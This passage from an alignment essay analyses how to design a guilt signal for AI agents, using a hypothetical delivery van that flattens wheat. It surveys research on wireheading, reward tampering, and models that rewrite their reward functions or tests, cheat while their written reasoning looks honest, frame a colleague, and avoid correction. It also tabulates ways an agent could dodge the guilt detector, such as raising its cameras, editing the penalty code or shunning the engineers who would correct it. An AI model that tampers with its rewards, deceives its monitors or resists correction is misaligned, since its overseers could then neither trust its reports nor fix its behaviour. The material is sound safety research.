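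The pessimist starts from how Byrnes reacts when tempted to say something dishonest. He imagines someone catching him and how ashamed he would be, because getting caught is at least faintly plausible. A vastly more capable machine could devise lies that nobody could detect, so it would stop imagining being caught. Approval Reward would then secure cooperation only among people of similar power, who can catch and shame each other.

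A powerful machine whose goal was approval could also get it by force. It could brainwash people into admiring it, then alter their brains so that they could admire it more than anyone has ever admired anything.

The optimist replies that people also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, though nobody plans to brainwash a cartoon character. These people are motivated by pride in being a certain kind of person, which need not involve anyone's future reaction. Byrnes writes in reply to a reader that some people act on their self-image when they are confident that nobody will find out, and even when they expect those they love to despise them for it.

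The optimist also examines the image of getting caught. Byrnes dreads being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind. But when he is sure he is right, disagreeing with someone in public hardly troubles him, although he knows it will annoy them and lower their opinion of him. If he simply feared disapproval, he would dread the public disagreement more. He concludes that he fears failing to be honest and correct, and that he minds this in private as well.

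This is a good argument about Byrnes, but he calls himself more neurotic than most people, and introspection is a poor guide to what would happen if the chance of detection really fell to zero. He has also said elsewhere that people can be consciously sure they won't be caught and still react as if they might be. If so, human pride has always operated alongside some sense that one might be caught.

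The pessimist next argues that pride may need renewal, with imagined approval lasting only if people also experience real approval and real shame from time to time. People who are isolated or have unchecked power over others tend to go astray. The optimist offers Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample, since he held great though not absolute power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. The optimist adds that if people do need this renewal, the need may come from some feature of the brain that engineers could adjust in a machine. The pessimist doubts this because a machine whose reactions stopped updating would run into other problems.

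Both sides agree that fear of detection is a bad foundation for good conduct. A ruthless machine that only feared getting caught would wait for a plan good enough to be safe. Byrnes concludes that some virtuous motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but that this is "not automatic" and requires a certain kind of setup.

The reader who expected a few per cent of people to keep pressing Omega's button argued that people behave well largely because they depend on each other and because the police catch offenders fairly reliably. The reader's examples were the colonisation of Africa and the United Fruit Company's dealings in Latin America, where no higher authority could punish the offenders and they did enormous harm. Byrnes agreed with all of this, and said that he cites human kindness to show that it is possible and makes no claim about how common it is.

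### The objection from slavery

The reader of *Perils* who brought up slavery thought we didn't need to imagine distant aliens, since for most of history almost nobody objected to slavery. The victims were physically present, with human faces and voices. If Byrnes is right about the innate detectors, compassion should have been strongest under these conditions.

The claim is too sweeping, since the slaves themselves objected, but a great many owners do seem to have been untroubled. Byrnes replied that the existence of compassion calls for explanation, but indifference needs no special explanation. He is indifferent to countless things, such as whether a tree has an odd or even number of leaves.

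That answers the charge that his theory is false, because the theory allows for people who see others as unimportant or as less than human. It doesn't much help an engineer who needs a guilt signal to work when the agent is dealing with a particular farmer. The history also doesn't show what went wrong in the owners, who caused the same suffering whether or not they felt guilt. Some may never have felt any, which would be a failure of the detector. Others may have felt a pang and learned to explain it away, which would be preemption.

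The reader concluded that the morality worth having comes more from culture and explicit reasoning than from instinct. Hardly anyone before the 18th century had anything like a utilitarian's concern for all suffering, and people who feel it today have had to learn it. Byrnes answered that culture has to draw on feelings people already have. Movements for compassion draw on compassion and xenophobic ones on other instincts, but no movement campaigns for trees to have an even number of leaves, because no existing feeling supports that cause. He also thinks people absorb culture because they want to be like those they admire.

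If that is right, pride does not protect a victim when everyone a person admires ignores that victim. A slave owner whose friends and heroes all kept slaves could imagine their reactions vividly and never feel ashamed. A reader of Byrnes's post about Alex and Hugh raised the general problem that nothing corrects imagined approval when it departs from what is good. Byrnes replied that he was describing something people do and had no plan yet for using it in a machine.

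Admiring others can widen what someone cares about as well as narrow it. *Notes on technical alignment* describes someone who saw bees as little automatons until their friends started caring about bees, and then cared too. A delivery agent that learned from drivers who swerve to avoid crops might be ashamed to flatten one. If it learned from drivers who all cut across the field, it could be proud of arriving on time and feel no shame about the crop, even if it saw the farmer every day.

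## How this relates to wireheading and reward tampering

An agent that silences its guilt signal while it keeps flattening wheat is one case of an older problem. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains, and the rats stimulated themselves so compulsively that they neglected to eat. AI researchers took the term wireheading from this experiment and use it to mean obtaining reward by acting on the reward signal itself. Reward tampering is the wider category of raising measured reward by interfering with the reward process or its inputs instead of doing the intended task.

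Silencing guilt removes a penalty but supplies no pleasure, so the agent, unlike the rats, has no reason to give up everything else for it. The delivery agent still earns its 10 only by delivering parcels, so it would keep working. This matters to the farmer because the shop would notice nothing odd except that its van had become faster.

Byrnes argues that even ordinary wireheading would be dangerous. An agent planning to wirehead would expect people to shut it down and repair it, so it would have a reason to stop them. An agent that had silenced its guilt would have the same reason.

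### Tampering with the function or with its inputs

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two types of tampering. In the first, the agent inappropriately influences the reward function, either by changing its code or by interfering with the way people correct it. In the second, the agent influences the information that the reward function has about the world. For example, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving.

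Input tampering is harder to define, because an agent's inputs change whenever it moves its sensors. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent tampers when it pushes the relationship between its inputs and the relevant facts outside the range its designers intended. A rough way to check that relationship is to ask whether the input would change if the fact did. Flattening the wheat changes the images when the van's cameras point at the field, but not when they point at the sky. But the van has to move its cameras to drive, so whether raising them counts as tampering depends on how much movement the designers meant to allow.

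The two types were not designed with guilt in mind, but most ways of preempting guilt fit one or the other.

| What the delivery agent does | What it interferes with | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Edits the penalty code | The rules of the guilt signal | Function tampering |
| Avoids designers who would correct the code | Updates to those rules | Function tampering |
| Points its cameras at the sky | The images the detector receives | Input tampering |
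| Never considers whether the field is planted | The thoughts the detector reads | Input tampering, if the detector reads thoughts |
| Talks itself into believing that the wheat will recover | The beliefs the detector reads | Input tampering, if the detector reads beliefs |
| Hires a courier, when the detector counts only its own wheels | Nothing | Neither, since the rules themselves miss the harm |

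The boundary is less clear if the trigger detector learns. When the agent stays away from the farmer, the detector gets no sign of the farmer's loss that day, which is an effect on its input. The detector also loses an example that might have trained it to recognise such losses in future, which is closer to interfering with a correction.

Everitt and colleagues analyse both types with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to its reward. A diagram of the delivery agent would include these paths:

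- route → wheat → camera images → trigger detector → guilt signal → reward
- camera angle → camera images → trigger detector → guilt signal → reward
- choice of what to inspect → beliefs → trigger detector → guilt signal → reward
- edits to the code → guilt signal → reward

Only the first path passes through the wheat. The designers want the agent to reduce its guilt along that path, and the remedies are meant to remove the other paths or make them useless. A diagram like this can prove that an agent has no reason to tamper, but not that it has one, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another. For example, if the farmer rang after every crossing, the camera angle would make no difference to the agent's reward.

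### Judging plans by the present penalty

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy for function tampering while designing agents that could rewrite all their own code. Such an agent should score imagined futures with the reward function it has now, whatever function it would have by then. Let s be the state of the world at a later time t, and let θ stand for the settings of the reward function. An ordinary agent planning at time k adds up

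R(s at time t; θ at time t)

and Schmidhuber's agent adds up

R(s at time t; θ at time k).

Suppose that switching off the guilt signal takes the delivery agent time, which lowers its reward by 1. An agent that forecasts the reward it will actually receive values switching the signal off and then crossing at 10 − 1 = 9, so it does that. An agent that judges plans by its present reward function still subtracts 8 for the damage to the crop, so it values the same plan at 10 − 1 − 8 = 1 and takes the road, which is worth 6.

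Two versions of Schmidhuber's agent respond differently to being corrected. Everitt and colleagues tested them in a small simulated world where the agent is supposed to collect diamonds, but its reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake. Passing a square marked "user" corrects the function, and stepping on other squares lets the agent reset the function itself. An ordinary agent resets it to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. One version of Schmidhuber's agent foresees that a corrected function would make it stop collecting rocks, so it avoids the user. The other version plans as if its present function would govern all its later choices, so it has no reason to avoid the user or reset the function, and it ends up collecting diamonds.

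Suppose the designers notice that the guilt signal doesn't respond to crushed beehives and want to update it to include them. The first version of the delivery agent might avoid the update. The second wouldn't, but it would also have no reason to protect its guilt signal from a careless engineer. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two versions depends on whether it matters more that the agent protects its reward function or that people can change it.

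Both versions rely on the reward function being private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If farmers could read the van's guilt settings and opened their gates only to vans with strict settings, the agent could have a reason to change the settings to win their trust.

A larger gap remains even when the function is private. The present penalty for flattened wheat is 8, but if the detector recognises flattened wheat from camera images, it will find none in an imagined future where the cameras are raised. The agent's present function therefore values that plan at 9, and the van crosses the field with the guilt signal intact.

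### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box", a device between an agent and the world that lets the agent change what it observes in any way it chooses. They asked which of four idealised agents would use this extreme form of input tampering.

A reinforcement-learning agent would use the box, because its reward is part of what it observes and it can set the box to show the maximum reward of 1 for ever. Suppose the agent believes with probability P that the box exists, and would average a reward of r without using it. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), which assumes the agent would get the maximum reward if there were no box. The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is two-thirds if r is 0.5, and exploring its surroundings can make it that confident.

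A goal-seeking agent would also use the box if it recognises success by what it observes. So would an agent that wants to predict its observations, since the box lets it make them perfectly predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would avoid constant use of the box, because it can learn little from a display it has programmed itself. But that agent would be a poor model for built-in guilt, because it might drive a van over wheat to find out what happens.

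None of these agents has to believe anything false. The reinforcement-learning agent uses the box because it knows the box is producing its reward. Accurate beliefs therefore don't protect a guilt signal that depends on raw observations.

The box can also deprive the agent of information, as raising the cameras does. Everitt and colleagues point out that this loss discourages tampering when the agent and its reward function use the same observations, because the agent needs them to plan. If the detector had its own camera, the agent could interfere with that camera and still see the road.

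### Hibbard's reply

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposed defining what an agent wants in terms of its world model, an idea he took from his own motives. His dogs are out of sight as he writes, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about how they are. A pleasant picture of them would not satisfy that concern, so he has a reason to avoid anything that would stop him from knowing their true state.

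In one of Hibbard's two simple examples, the agent observes a variable that keeps its value for four steps and then changes at random. The agent scores a point each time it correctly predicts the next value. If it watches the variable, it can be sure on three steps out of four and has to guess on the fourth, so it is right 87.5% of the time. If it uses the delusion box to overwrite what it sees, it loses track and is right only half the time, so it leaves the box alone. Hibbard presents both examples as demonstrations, not as a proof for agents in general. He also notes that in a world with no chance events, an agent that had learned an accurate model would no longer need to look.

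Applied to guilt, his proposal penalizes the agent for the damage it believes it does. If the agent knows the wheat is there, raising the cameras over it is then worth 10 − 1 − 8 = 1. This handles the case that Schmidhuber's remedy did not.

But guilt doesn't give an agent the same reason to look that Hibbard's agents have. They earn points for matching a hidden fact, so they do better the more they know, whereas an agent with guilt is penalised when the fact is bad. Suppose it has crossed the field and believes there is a 0.7 chance that the crop is ruined, and the penalty is 8 times that probability. Its expected penalty is 0.7 × 8 = 5.6. If it goes back to check, it has a 0.7 chance of a penalty of 8 and a 0.3 chance of none, which also averages 5.6. So if its beliefs are honest, checking doesn't change its expected penalty unless it can act on the answer, and without that benefit even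 a short detour would deter it.

That calculation also assumes that the agent's beliefs are right on average. The agent that inspected only the fields that looked green from the gate came to put the chance of ruin at 0.25, which would cut its expected penalty to 2. Hibbard's design guards against part of this. The agent learns its model under a separate training goal before its real goal takes over, and the model is the most probable explanation of the agent's whole history, including its own actions. Such a model would account for which fields the agent had skipped. Predictive learning in a real agent only approximates this, and the agent can still choose its evidence.

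*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a web page about the proposal, accepts that the agent needs an accurate model but argues that an inaccurate one would cause much simpler failures than wireheading. For example, someone who mistook a pistol for a hair dryer might shoot themselves while drying their hair. This is reassuring about mistakes that hurt the agent itself, such as those about ditches, but not about mistakes about the wheat, which hurt only the farmer.

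The model must also contain something for the penalty to refer to. Hibbard says designers would have to specify it in advance, for example by describing a person whose health matters, and the agent would have to find what fits that description in its learned model. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent trained to predict its observations benefits from representing a fact only if some future observation could reveal it. A Dreamer-like agent that never saw the field could therefore have the same gap in its beliefs as a MuZero-like one.

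Further learning can also break the match. Suppose the penalty depends on two numbers in the agent's model, and (0.9, 0.1) means that the wheat is probably standing. After more training, the same numbers might mean that it is probably flattened, and the penalty would then favor flattened wheat. An agent that foresaw this might try to keep its model from changing, even if it learned less as a result. Everitt and colleagues show that the version ignoring such changes when planning has no reason to interfere with its model, provided that the reward function is fixed and the model is private.

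They also consider basing reward on the agent's full history of actions and observations. A guilt signal based on that history could penalise the agent for raising its cameras over a planted field, because the history would include both the movement and the van's position. In principle this always works if some fixed way of acting reliably does the task, because the function can reward only that way of acting. But designers who could write down the right action for every situation could program the agent to take it. A practical version would have to detect from the record whether a camera movement had hidden anything. It would also need protection from function tampering, because an agent that had already replaced the penalty wouldn't be penalised for doing so.

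An agent that is still learning what counts as wrong can also avoid guilt by influencing what it learns. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes deluding oneself to satisfy a fixed goal from shifting the evidence towards goals that are easier to satisfy. Hibbard's approach addresses the first. A delivery agent could do the second by learning its standards only from drivers who cut across fields. It could then have accurate beliefs about the wheat and still feel no guilt.

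### Guilt as a warning and guilt as a nuisance

These designs specify in advance what the agent wants. A brain-like agent has to learn what to want, and may come to value something other than what the guilt signal was meant to protect.

An agent that has learned that ruined crops are bad in themselves has a reason to keep its guilt signal working, because the signal helps it notice when it is doing something it already wants to avoid. In this sense the agent endorses its guilt. For an agent that has learned only that penalties are bad, the signal is a nuisance, like the chime that sounds when a driver's seat belt is undone. Offering to make the detector more sensitive would distinguish the two agents. The first would accept, even though its penalties might rise for a while, and the second would refuse.

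Byrnes argues that the first agent is possible using a thought experiment. Suppose the person you most admire tells you that the moon is wonderful, and you come to love it. A supervillain then threatens to blow it up. You could protect your feelings by arranging to believe that a paper circle taped to your ceiling is the moon, but you wouldn't, because you judge that plan by what you value now, and it leaves the moon destroyed. By the same reasoning, a delivery agent that valued the farmer's crop would reject a plan to flatten the wheat and then make itself believe the wheat had recovered.

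A reader replied that people do this all the time. Someone who says they value peace and harmony may just avoid arguments, which makes the conflict harder to resolve. Pointing this out may not help, because they judge the criticism by their present values, under which avoiding arguments counts as harmony. Someone who has accepted the paper moon would likewise see little reason to swap it for a distant rock that is much harder to protect. The reader added that people under stress tend to retreat from a difficult goal to an easier one that resembles it.

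Byrnes agreed that such failures occur in people and could occur in an AGI, but he rejected the reader's further claim that nobody can value what they can't perceive. People can care about creatures too far away ever to see. Byrnes's argument is compatible with the reader's examples. The argument explains why an agent would protect whatever it values, and the examples show that what it values may be a poor copy of what it was supposed to value. If the delivery agent had learned to value a clean record with farmers, it would protect the record.

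Foresight protects values in the same way, as when Byrnes refuses to try cigarettes. In a stronger example from *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, a man who has spent years campaigning for nuclear disarmament is offered a drug that would leave him at peace with the world as it is. He refuses because he wants the campaign to succeed. Byrnes thinks advanced AIs will resist changes to their desires by default, though he notes that people often welcome such changes as they get older.

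Hibbard proves, under some assumptions, that an agent that judges changes by its present goals will never choose to change those goals. The result holds whatever the goals are, so it applies equally to a preference for quick deliveries and a concern for wheat.

Another design from Everitt and colleagues comes close to endorsed guilt. Its agent tries to do what its users intend and treats their feedback as evidence of that. Under assumptions like those for Schmidhuber's agent, the agent's only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. A delivery agent of this kind would want to hear from the farmer, since blocking the call would hide the wrong without undoing it. But the designers have to tell the agent how feedback relates to what people intend. If they told it that farmers complain about everything, it would ignore a justified complaint. An agent too eager for information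 might also get it by unwelcome means, such as interrogating the farmer.

### What machines have done

Machine experiments on wireheading and reward tampering have used rewards for ordinary tasks. None of the agents had a built-in penalty for registering that it had wronged someone, so the experiments are relevant to guilt only in showing what learners do when they can alter a measurement.

The closest match to pointing the cameras at the sky, and one of the oldest, is one of the small simulated worlds in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). The agent earns reward for tomatoes that look watered, while a second score, hidden from the agent, counts the tomatoes that really are watered. One square works like a bucket over the agent's head, making every tomato look watered. Stepping onto that square raises the reward while the plants dry out. Leike and colleagues designed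 this world to isolate the problem, and the bucket is much easier to find than most ways of fooling a real detector.

More recent evidence comes from language models. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which Carson Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward functions without being trained to do so. This happened less than 1% of the time, but further training against cheating did not eliminate it. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how reward is measured. The review describes the evidence on it as consistent but weak, partly because ordinary training may not include such a series of tasks.

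Experimenters can produce function tampering much more easily when they give a model access to whatever scores it. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), models that could edit the tests for their own code learned to replace them with tests that always passed. The researchers gave the models this access to study the behaviour, and note that restricting access would usually be simpler than changing the model.

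In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to misbehave in unrelated tests. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment with four openly available models. In one version, they described the possible cheats and told the models not to use them, but all four still learned to cheat under most training settings.

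The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. After learning about the cheats from invented documents and then training on the tasks, one model framed a colleague in 65% of trials of one test, but misbehaved in at most 6% of trials in each of the other three. If something similar happened with guilt, an agent that learned to look away from wheat might also treat people worse in other ways, but these results are only weak evidence for that.

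Some of the models also cheated while their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. Golechha and colleagues saw this more often when training penalised the model for drifting far from its original behaviour. Any guilt signal based on an agent's thoughts could miss this kind of cheating, since the readable thoughts may not be the ones that led to the action.

An agent grades itself when its guilt signal relies on its own verdict. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested a simple version of this with two small language models that did a task and then graded their own work. In one condition, the grade became the reward. In another, the models still graded themselves, but an outside measure set the reward.

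A model rewarded according to its own grades for one-sentence summaries of news articles soon gave itself about 0.95 out of 1, while the measured quality of its summaries stayed near 0.05. A model rewarded for measured quality reached about 0.20 on that measure. Self-grades for summaries exceeded measured quality by about 0.92 when they set the reward and 0.55 when they didn't, so much of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence. For judging whether film reviews were positive or negative, where the right answer is clearer, the gap was only about 0.20 even when self-grades set the reward.

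The people in the wishful-thinking experiments likewise misjudged vague evidence more than clear evidence. Whether a driver has wronged a farmer is often a vague question, more like how good a summary is than whether a film review is positive. Africa and Ting found that setting the reward from outside removed most of the incentive to inflate grades. Designers can do the same with a guilt signal when others can check the facts, such as the state of a field, but they most wanted guilt for the harms that nobody else sees.

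## Designing a guilt signal that is harder to avoid

Where outside checks aren't possible, designers would have to make the guilt signal harder to avoid. Researchers have built several agents with guilt or moral penalties, mostly to test whether the penalties change behaviour at all.

### Agents that could only behave better

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained language models to play the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting always pays a player more in that round, but both do worse if both defect. A follow-up, *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026), summarises the reward they used as

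total reward = game payoff + α × moral reward for the move

where α sets how much morality counts. With this reward, an agent could unlearn a selfish strategy that it had picked up earlier. Tennant and colleagues also found that some of the moral strategies carried over to other simple games.

The moral reward depended on the agent's own move, which the agent couldn't hide, so it could avoid a penalty only by playing differently. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a moral penalty can change conduct when the agent can't evade it, but it can't show what an agent would do if evasion were possible. The 2026 follow-up may have made evasion possible by adding a second reward, based on another language model's grade of the agent's written moral reasoning. An agent could raise that grade by writing more persuasive reasons. The researchers deduct marks for gaming the grade, but they have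 not checked the grader against human moral judgements.

Researchers have also used the same game to test whether guilt can survive in a population. In *Guilt for Non-Humans*, Pereira, Han and colleagues argued that guilt could make artificial agents more cooperative, partly because an agent that foresees guilt has a reason not to do harm. Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023; journal version 2025) simulated this in *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt*, using agents that copied the strategies of high-scoring neighbours. Guilty agents lost points after defecting. Some then began to cooperate, while others kept defecting and losing points.

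The guilt penalty had to be about as large as what an agent gave up by cooperating, or agents that accepted the penalty and kept defecting would displace those that reformed. But when every agent played every other, a much larger penalty let defectors who felt no guilt take over. The most successful guilt-prone agents felt no guilt towards partners who wronged them without remorse, which protected them from exploitation. They did best when every agent played only with its neighbours.

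None of the six strategies allowed an agent with guilt to defect without registering it, so no single agent could preempt its guilt. The population could still lose its guilt because agents could copy neighbours who had none. A delivery shop that kept replacing its slowest vans with copies of its fastest could accidentally do the same, and end up with the vans whose guilt signals worked worst.

The philosopher Sarita Rosenstock raises another difficulty in Science News' *Can AI ‘feel’ guilt?*. The simulated agents took a real loss that their partners could detect, whereas a chatbot loses almost nothing by apologizing. An AI with bad motives could fake remorse and then do the same thing again.

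### Agents with a way around the penalty

*An ethical adaptor* (Arkin and Ulam, 2009) describes a simulated military robot with a number that represents guilt. According to *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016), the number rises when operators criticise the robot, or when the robot finds that a strike did more damage than it had predicted. The number never falls during a mission. As it rises, the robot loses the use of its weapons, starting with the most destructive. Once the number reaches a maximum set by the designers, the robot can do only jobs such as reconnaissance.

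In one simulated mission, the robot drops a bomb after predicting no harm to civilians. Ground forces report two civilian deaths, and the robot detects a badly damaged building. Its guilt rises by

0.75 × [(2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 57.75

out of a maximum of 100. The first term in the brackets counts the deaths themselves. The second and third cover deaths and building damage beyond what the importance of the target allowed. The 0.75 reflects the importance of the mission, so the same deaths would bring less guilt on a more important one. Arkin and colleagues chose all these numbers arbitrarily, as a demonstration.

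Nearly all of this guilt comes from damage the robot didn't predict. A robot that learned to reduce its guilt could therefore predict more damage, although a separate component that vets each strike might then block it. The robot could also inspect the damage less carefully. The simulated robot had no reason to do either, because its guilt switched off weapons directly and wasn't part of a reward it was learning to increase. The simulation could show that the weapons switched off as intended, but not whether a robot that learns would find a way to keep them on.

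The best check on missed wrongs comes from text adventure games, in which players type commands such as "open door". For *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues read the source code of 25 games and marked the morally significant actions, rating their severity from 1 to 3. They then trained a language model on everyday moral judgements and used it as an "artificial conscience" to score each command the agent was considering. If a command scored as immoral enough, the program subtracted 10 from the command's estimated value, which effectively banned it.

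In another version, closer to guilt, each immoral action reduced the agent's reward by 0.5. The researchers also tested both versions using their own labels instead of the language model's judgements.

| Type of conscience | Source of moral judgements | Harm to others per game | Game completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Penalty in the reward | Language model | 2.15 | 3.68% |
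| Ban | Language model | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Penalty in the reward | Researchers' marks | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Ban | Researchers' marks | 0.13 | 3.52% |

The ban based on the language model reduced harm by about 39% and barely slowed the agent. But the language model received only the command, not the situation, so an agent could do harm with an innocent-sounding command. The marks let the researchers count the wrongs that the language model missed, and most of these disappeared when the marks replaced it. These averages don't show whether training pushed the agent towards wrongs that the conscience missed. The agents also completed less than 4% of a game on average, so they may have been too weak to find many ways around the conscience.

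Even with the researchers' marks, the penalty left almost ten times as much harm as the ban. A likely reason is that points in the game can outweigh a penalty of 0.5, whereas few rewards can outweigh the ban's deduction of 10. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the penalty has one advantage, which is that it can take account of an action's actual effects. A ban on crossing fields would protect the wheat, but it wouldn't cover a new short cut that turned out to drain a farmer's pond.

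### Penalising the agent for not looking

In the earlier example, the delivery agent values the road at 6 and crossing while looking away at 9 − 8p, where p is the chance that guilt fires anyway. If looking away works perfectly, p is 0 and crossing is worth 9. Suppose the designers add a penalty L for looking away. Crossing is then worth 9 − L, so L has to exceed 3 before the agent prefers the road. More generally, the agent takes the road when

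L > 3 − 8p

so a penalty of just over 1 is enough if p is 0.25.

When p is 0, a larger guilt penalty has no effect, but a penalty for looking away still works because it doesn't depend on the agent seeing the wheat. Someone or something does have to detect that the agent looked away. If the designers' check detects only half of these cases, the penalty L has to exceed 6. Detecting that the agent looked away is easier than detecting every harm, because the van's position and the angle of its cameras are enough.

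Those records wouldn't show whether the agent had thought about what it saw. The agent loses nothing by skipping that thought, and thinking it through was worth 5 in the earlier calculation, so a penalty for skipping it would have to exceed 5. The designers would also need a way to detect when the agent had skipped it.

An agent penalized for its ignorance may investigate too much. Suppose its doubt about whether a route will harm anyone starts at 0.5, and its penalty is 8 times the doubt that remains when it sets off. Each check halves the doubt but carries its own penalty of 0.4. The first check lowers the penalty for doubt by 2, the second by 1, the third by 0.5 and the fourth by only 0.25, so the agent stops after three. If the penalty were 80 times the remaining doubt, it would stop after six. If any doubt at all brought a fixed penalty, no number of checks would be enough, and the agent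 might never set off. Checks can also raise new questions. For example, an agent that looks for wheat may find a nest.

An agent that looks more also finds harms it didn't cause, and it may feel guilt for them. Suppose the rule makes it inspect the field whichever way it drives, hail has already ruined one field in four, and the detector can't tell hail damage from wheel damage. Taking the road and looking is then worth 6 − 0.25 × 8 = 4, so the penalty for crossing while looking away has to exceed 5 instead of 3. The record of causes that a guilt signal needs would prevent this, for example by letting the detector compare the damage with the van's route.

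The agent may also avoid responsibility altogether. After three checks, its remaining doubt reduces its reward by 0.5, the checks themselves by 1.2, and mistaken complaints from the farmer by 0.8 on average. The road is then worth 6 − 0.5 − 1.2 − 0.8 = 3.5. If a village with no fields nearby offers a reward of 5, the agent will prefer to go there, and the shop might assign the farmer's village to a driver with no guilt signal. The designers could reduce this problem by penalising the agent for refusing a route without good reason, but they would then have to define what counts as a good reason.

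### Other ways to keep the agent's attention on harm

The table compares a penalty of 4 for looking away with four other designs. Each row assumes that looking away would otherwise work perfectly and leaves out the side effects just described.

| Design | Crossing while looking away | Taking the road | How the agent could still avoid guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 4 for looking away | 5 | 6 | Look at the wheat but not think about the farmer |
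| Reward of 4 for attending to the farmer | 9 | 10 | Watch the farmer instead of the wheat |
| Involuntary attention to crop damage | 1 | 6 | Stay away from whatever triggers it |
| Guilt that responds to thoughts | 1 | 6 | Think of the trip in harmless terms |
| Satellite checks on a random 40% of crossings | 5.8 | 6 | Cross when clouds hide the field |

Rewarding attention, which Byrnes favours to some extent, gives the agent a reason to accept routes that involve people. This could offset its incentive to avoid responsibility. But the agent could pay attention to the farmer without noticing the harm. If it crossed the field while watching the farmer hang out washing, it would get 9 + 4 = 13, more than any other option in the table. A large reward could also make the van linger outside people's houses. The designers would do better to reward the agent for finding out how a trip had affected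 someone, and to stop the reward once it had done so.

If attention to damage is involuntary, the agent can't look away once something triggers it, so it gets 9 − 8 = 1. The agent can't switch the mechanism off, however valuable the delivery, but a van that can't stop attending to one broken stalk is distracted and therefore a danger to cyclists.

A guilt signal that responds to thoughts gives the same value of 1 if the detector recognises that the agent is thinking of the farmer's loss. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* considers three ways to make concepts of human feelings readable by such a detector. Engineers could give the machine human-like emotions and let it learn to recognise them in others. They could build the concepts by hand, but Byrnes suspects this makes little sense, because the hard part is how a feeling relates to everything else in the world,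 which the machine has to learn. Or they could let the machine watch people, for example in online videos, until it forms its own concepts of their feelings, and then find and label those concepts. Byrnes leans towards this last method.

With satellite checks, the agent can no longer choose the evidence. If the checks are random and catch all the damage they cover, p is 0.4 and crossing is worth 9 − 3.2 = 5.8, slightly less than the road. The agent must not be able to predict the checks, or it will cross when none is coming. Farmers may object to the surveillance, and satellites can't detect some harms, such as a frightened animal or a broken promise.

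Combining the designs lets each one be milder. If random checks catch a quarter of crossings, the penalty for looking away only needs to be slightly more than 1, which gives the agent less reason to investigate endlessly or refuse the route. The combination also leaves the agent fewer ways to avoid guilt, because the angle of the van's cameras can still be detected when clouds block the random checks.

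### Whether the detector should keep learning

Any detector that relies on learned concepts will need examples that people or sensors have labeled as harmful or harmless. Byrnes sees a problem in what happens next, and calls it the "visceral reaction updating dilemma".

If the detector keeps learning from new labels, changes in the world will eventually cause those labels to stop matching what the designers meant. Suppose the delivery agent's labels come from farmers' complaints, and the shop introduces a complaints line so tedious that farmers give up on it. The detector then gets hundreds of examples of flattened wheat with no complaint, and learns not to count flattening wheat as wrongdoing. An agent that understood this could speed up the process by making it even harder to complain.

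If the detector stops learning, its labels stay fixed while the agent's concepts and the world keep changing. A detector that learned about crushed crops from wheel tracks might not respond when the shop switches to drones and their downdraught flattens the wheat. Byrnes thinks that careful philosophical reflection alone could change an agent's concepts so much that the old labels would no longer mean what they used to.

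He finds both options intuitively unacceptable, and describes rejecting one plan after another over whichever problem he had just noticed. If forced to choose, he would mostly let the detector keep learning, mainly because people already live with reactions that keep changing with experience, for better and worse. He also expects a capable agent to use foresight to preserve the values that matter to it. And he hopes the first such machines would mainly help people work out how to handle advanced AI, so that some of the most disruptive changes would come only after that work had begun.

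The comparison with people is only mildly reassuring, because other people can usually object when someone's reactions drift. Foresight would also preserve the agent's bad values along with its good ones.

Designers could reduce the dilemma by controlling where new labels come from. If people inspected a random sample of fields and the detector learned only from those, the agent couldn't train it to treat crossing as harmless by silencing complaints. The detector could still learn about drones once inspectors had seen the damage they do. However, it would also learn the inspectors' mistakes, and nothing about harms they couldn't see.

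### An experiment to separate compliance from preemption

*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) describes the nearest existing test. Four language models had to decide whether to launch AI systems in fields such as healthcare and fraud detection. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150, and cancelling scored 0. Before deciding, a model could inspect evidence about a possible safety problem.

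In a targeted set of 50 scenarios, all four models always inspected the evidence when doing so lost them no points and had no consequences. When inspecting lost them 60 points, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected 72% of the time, GPT-5.5 33%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 32% and o3 18%. This looks more like an ordinary effort to save points than guilt avoidance.

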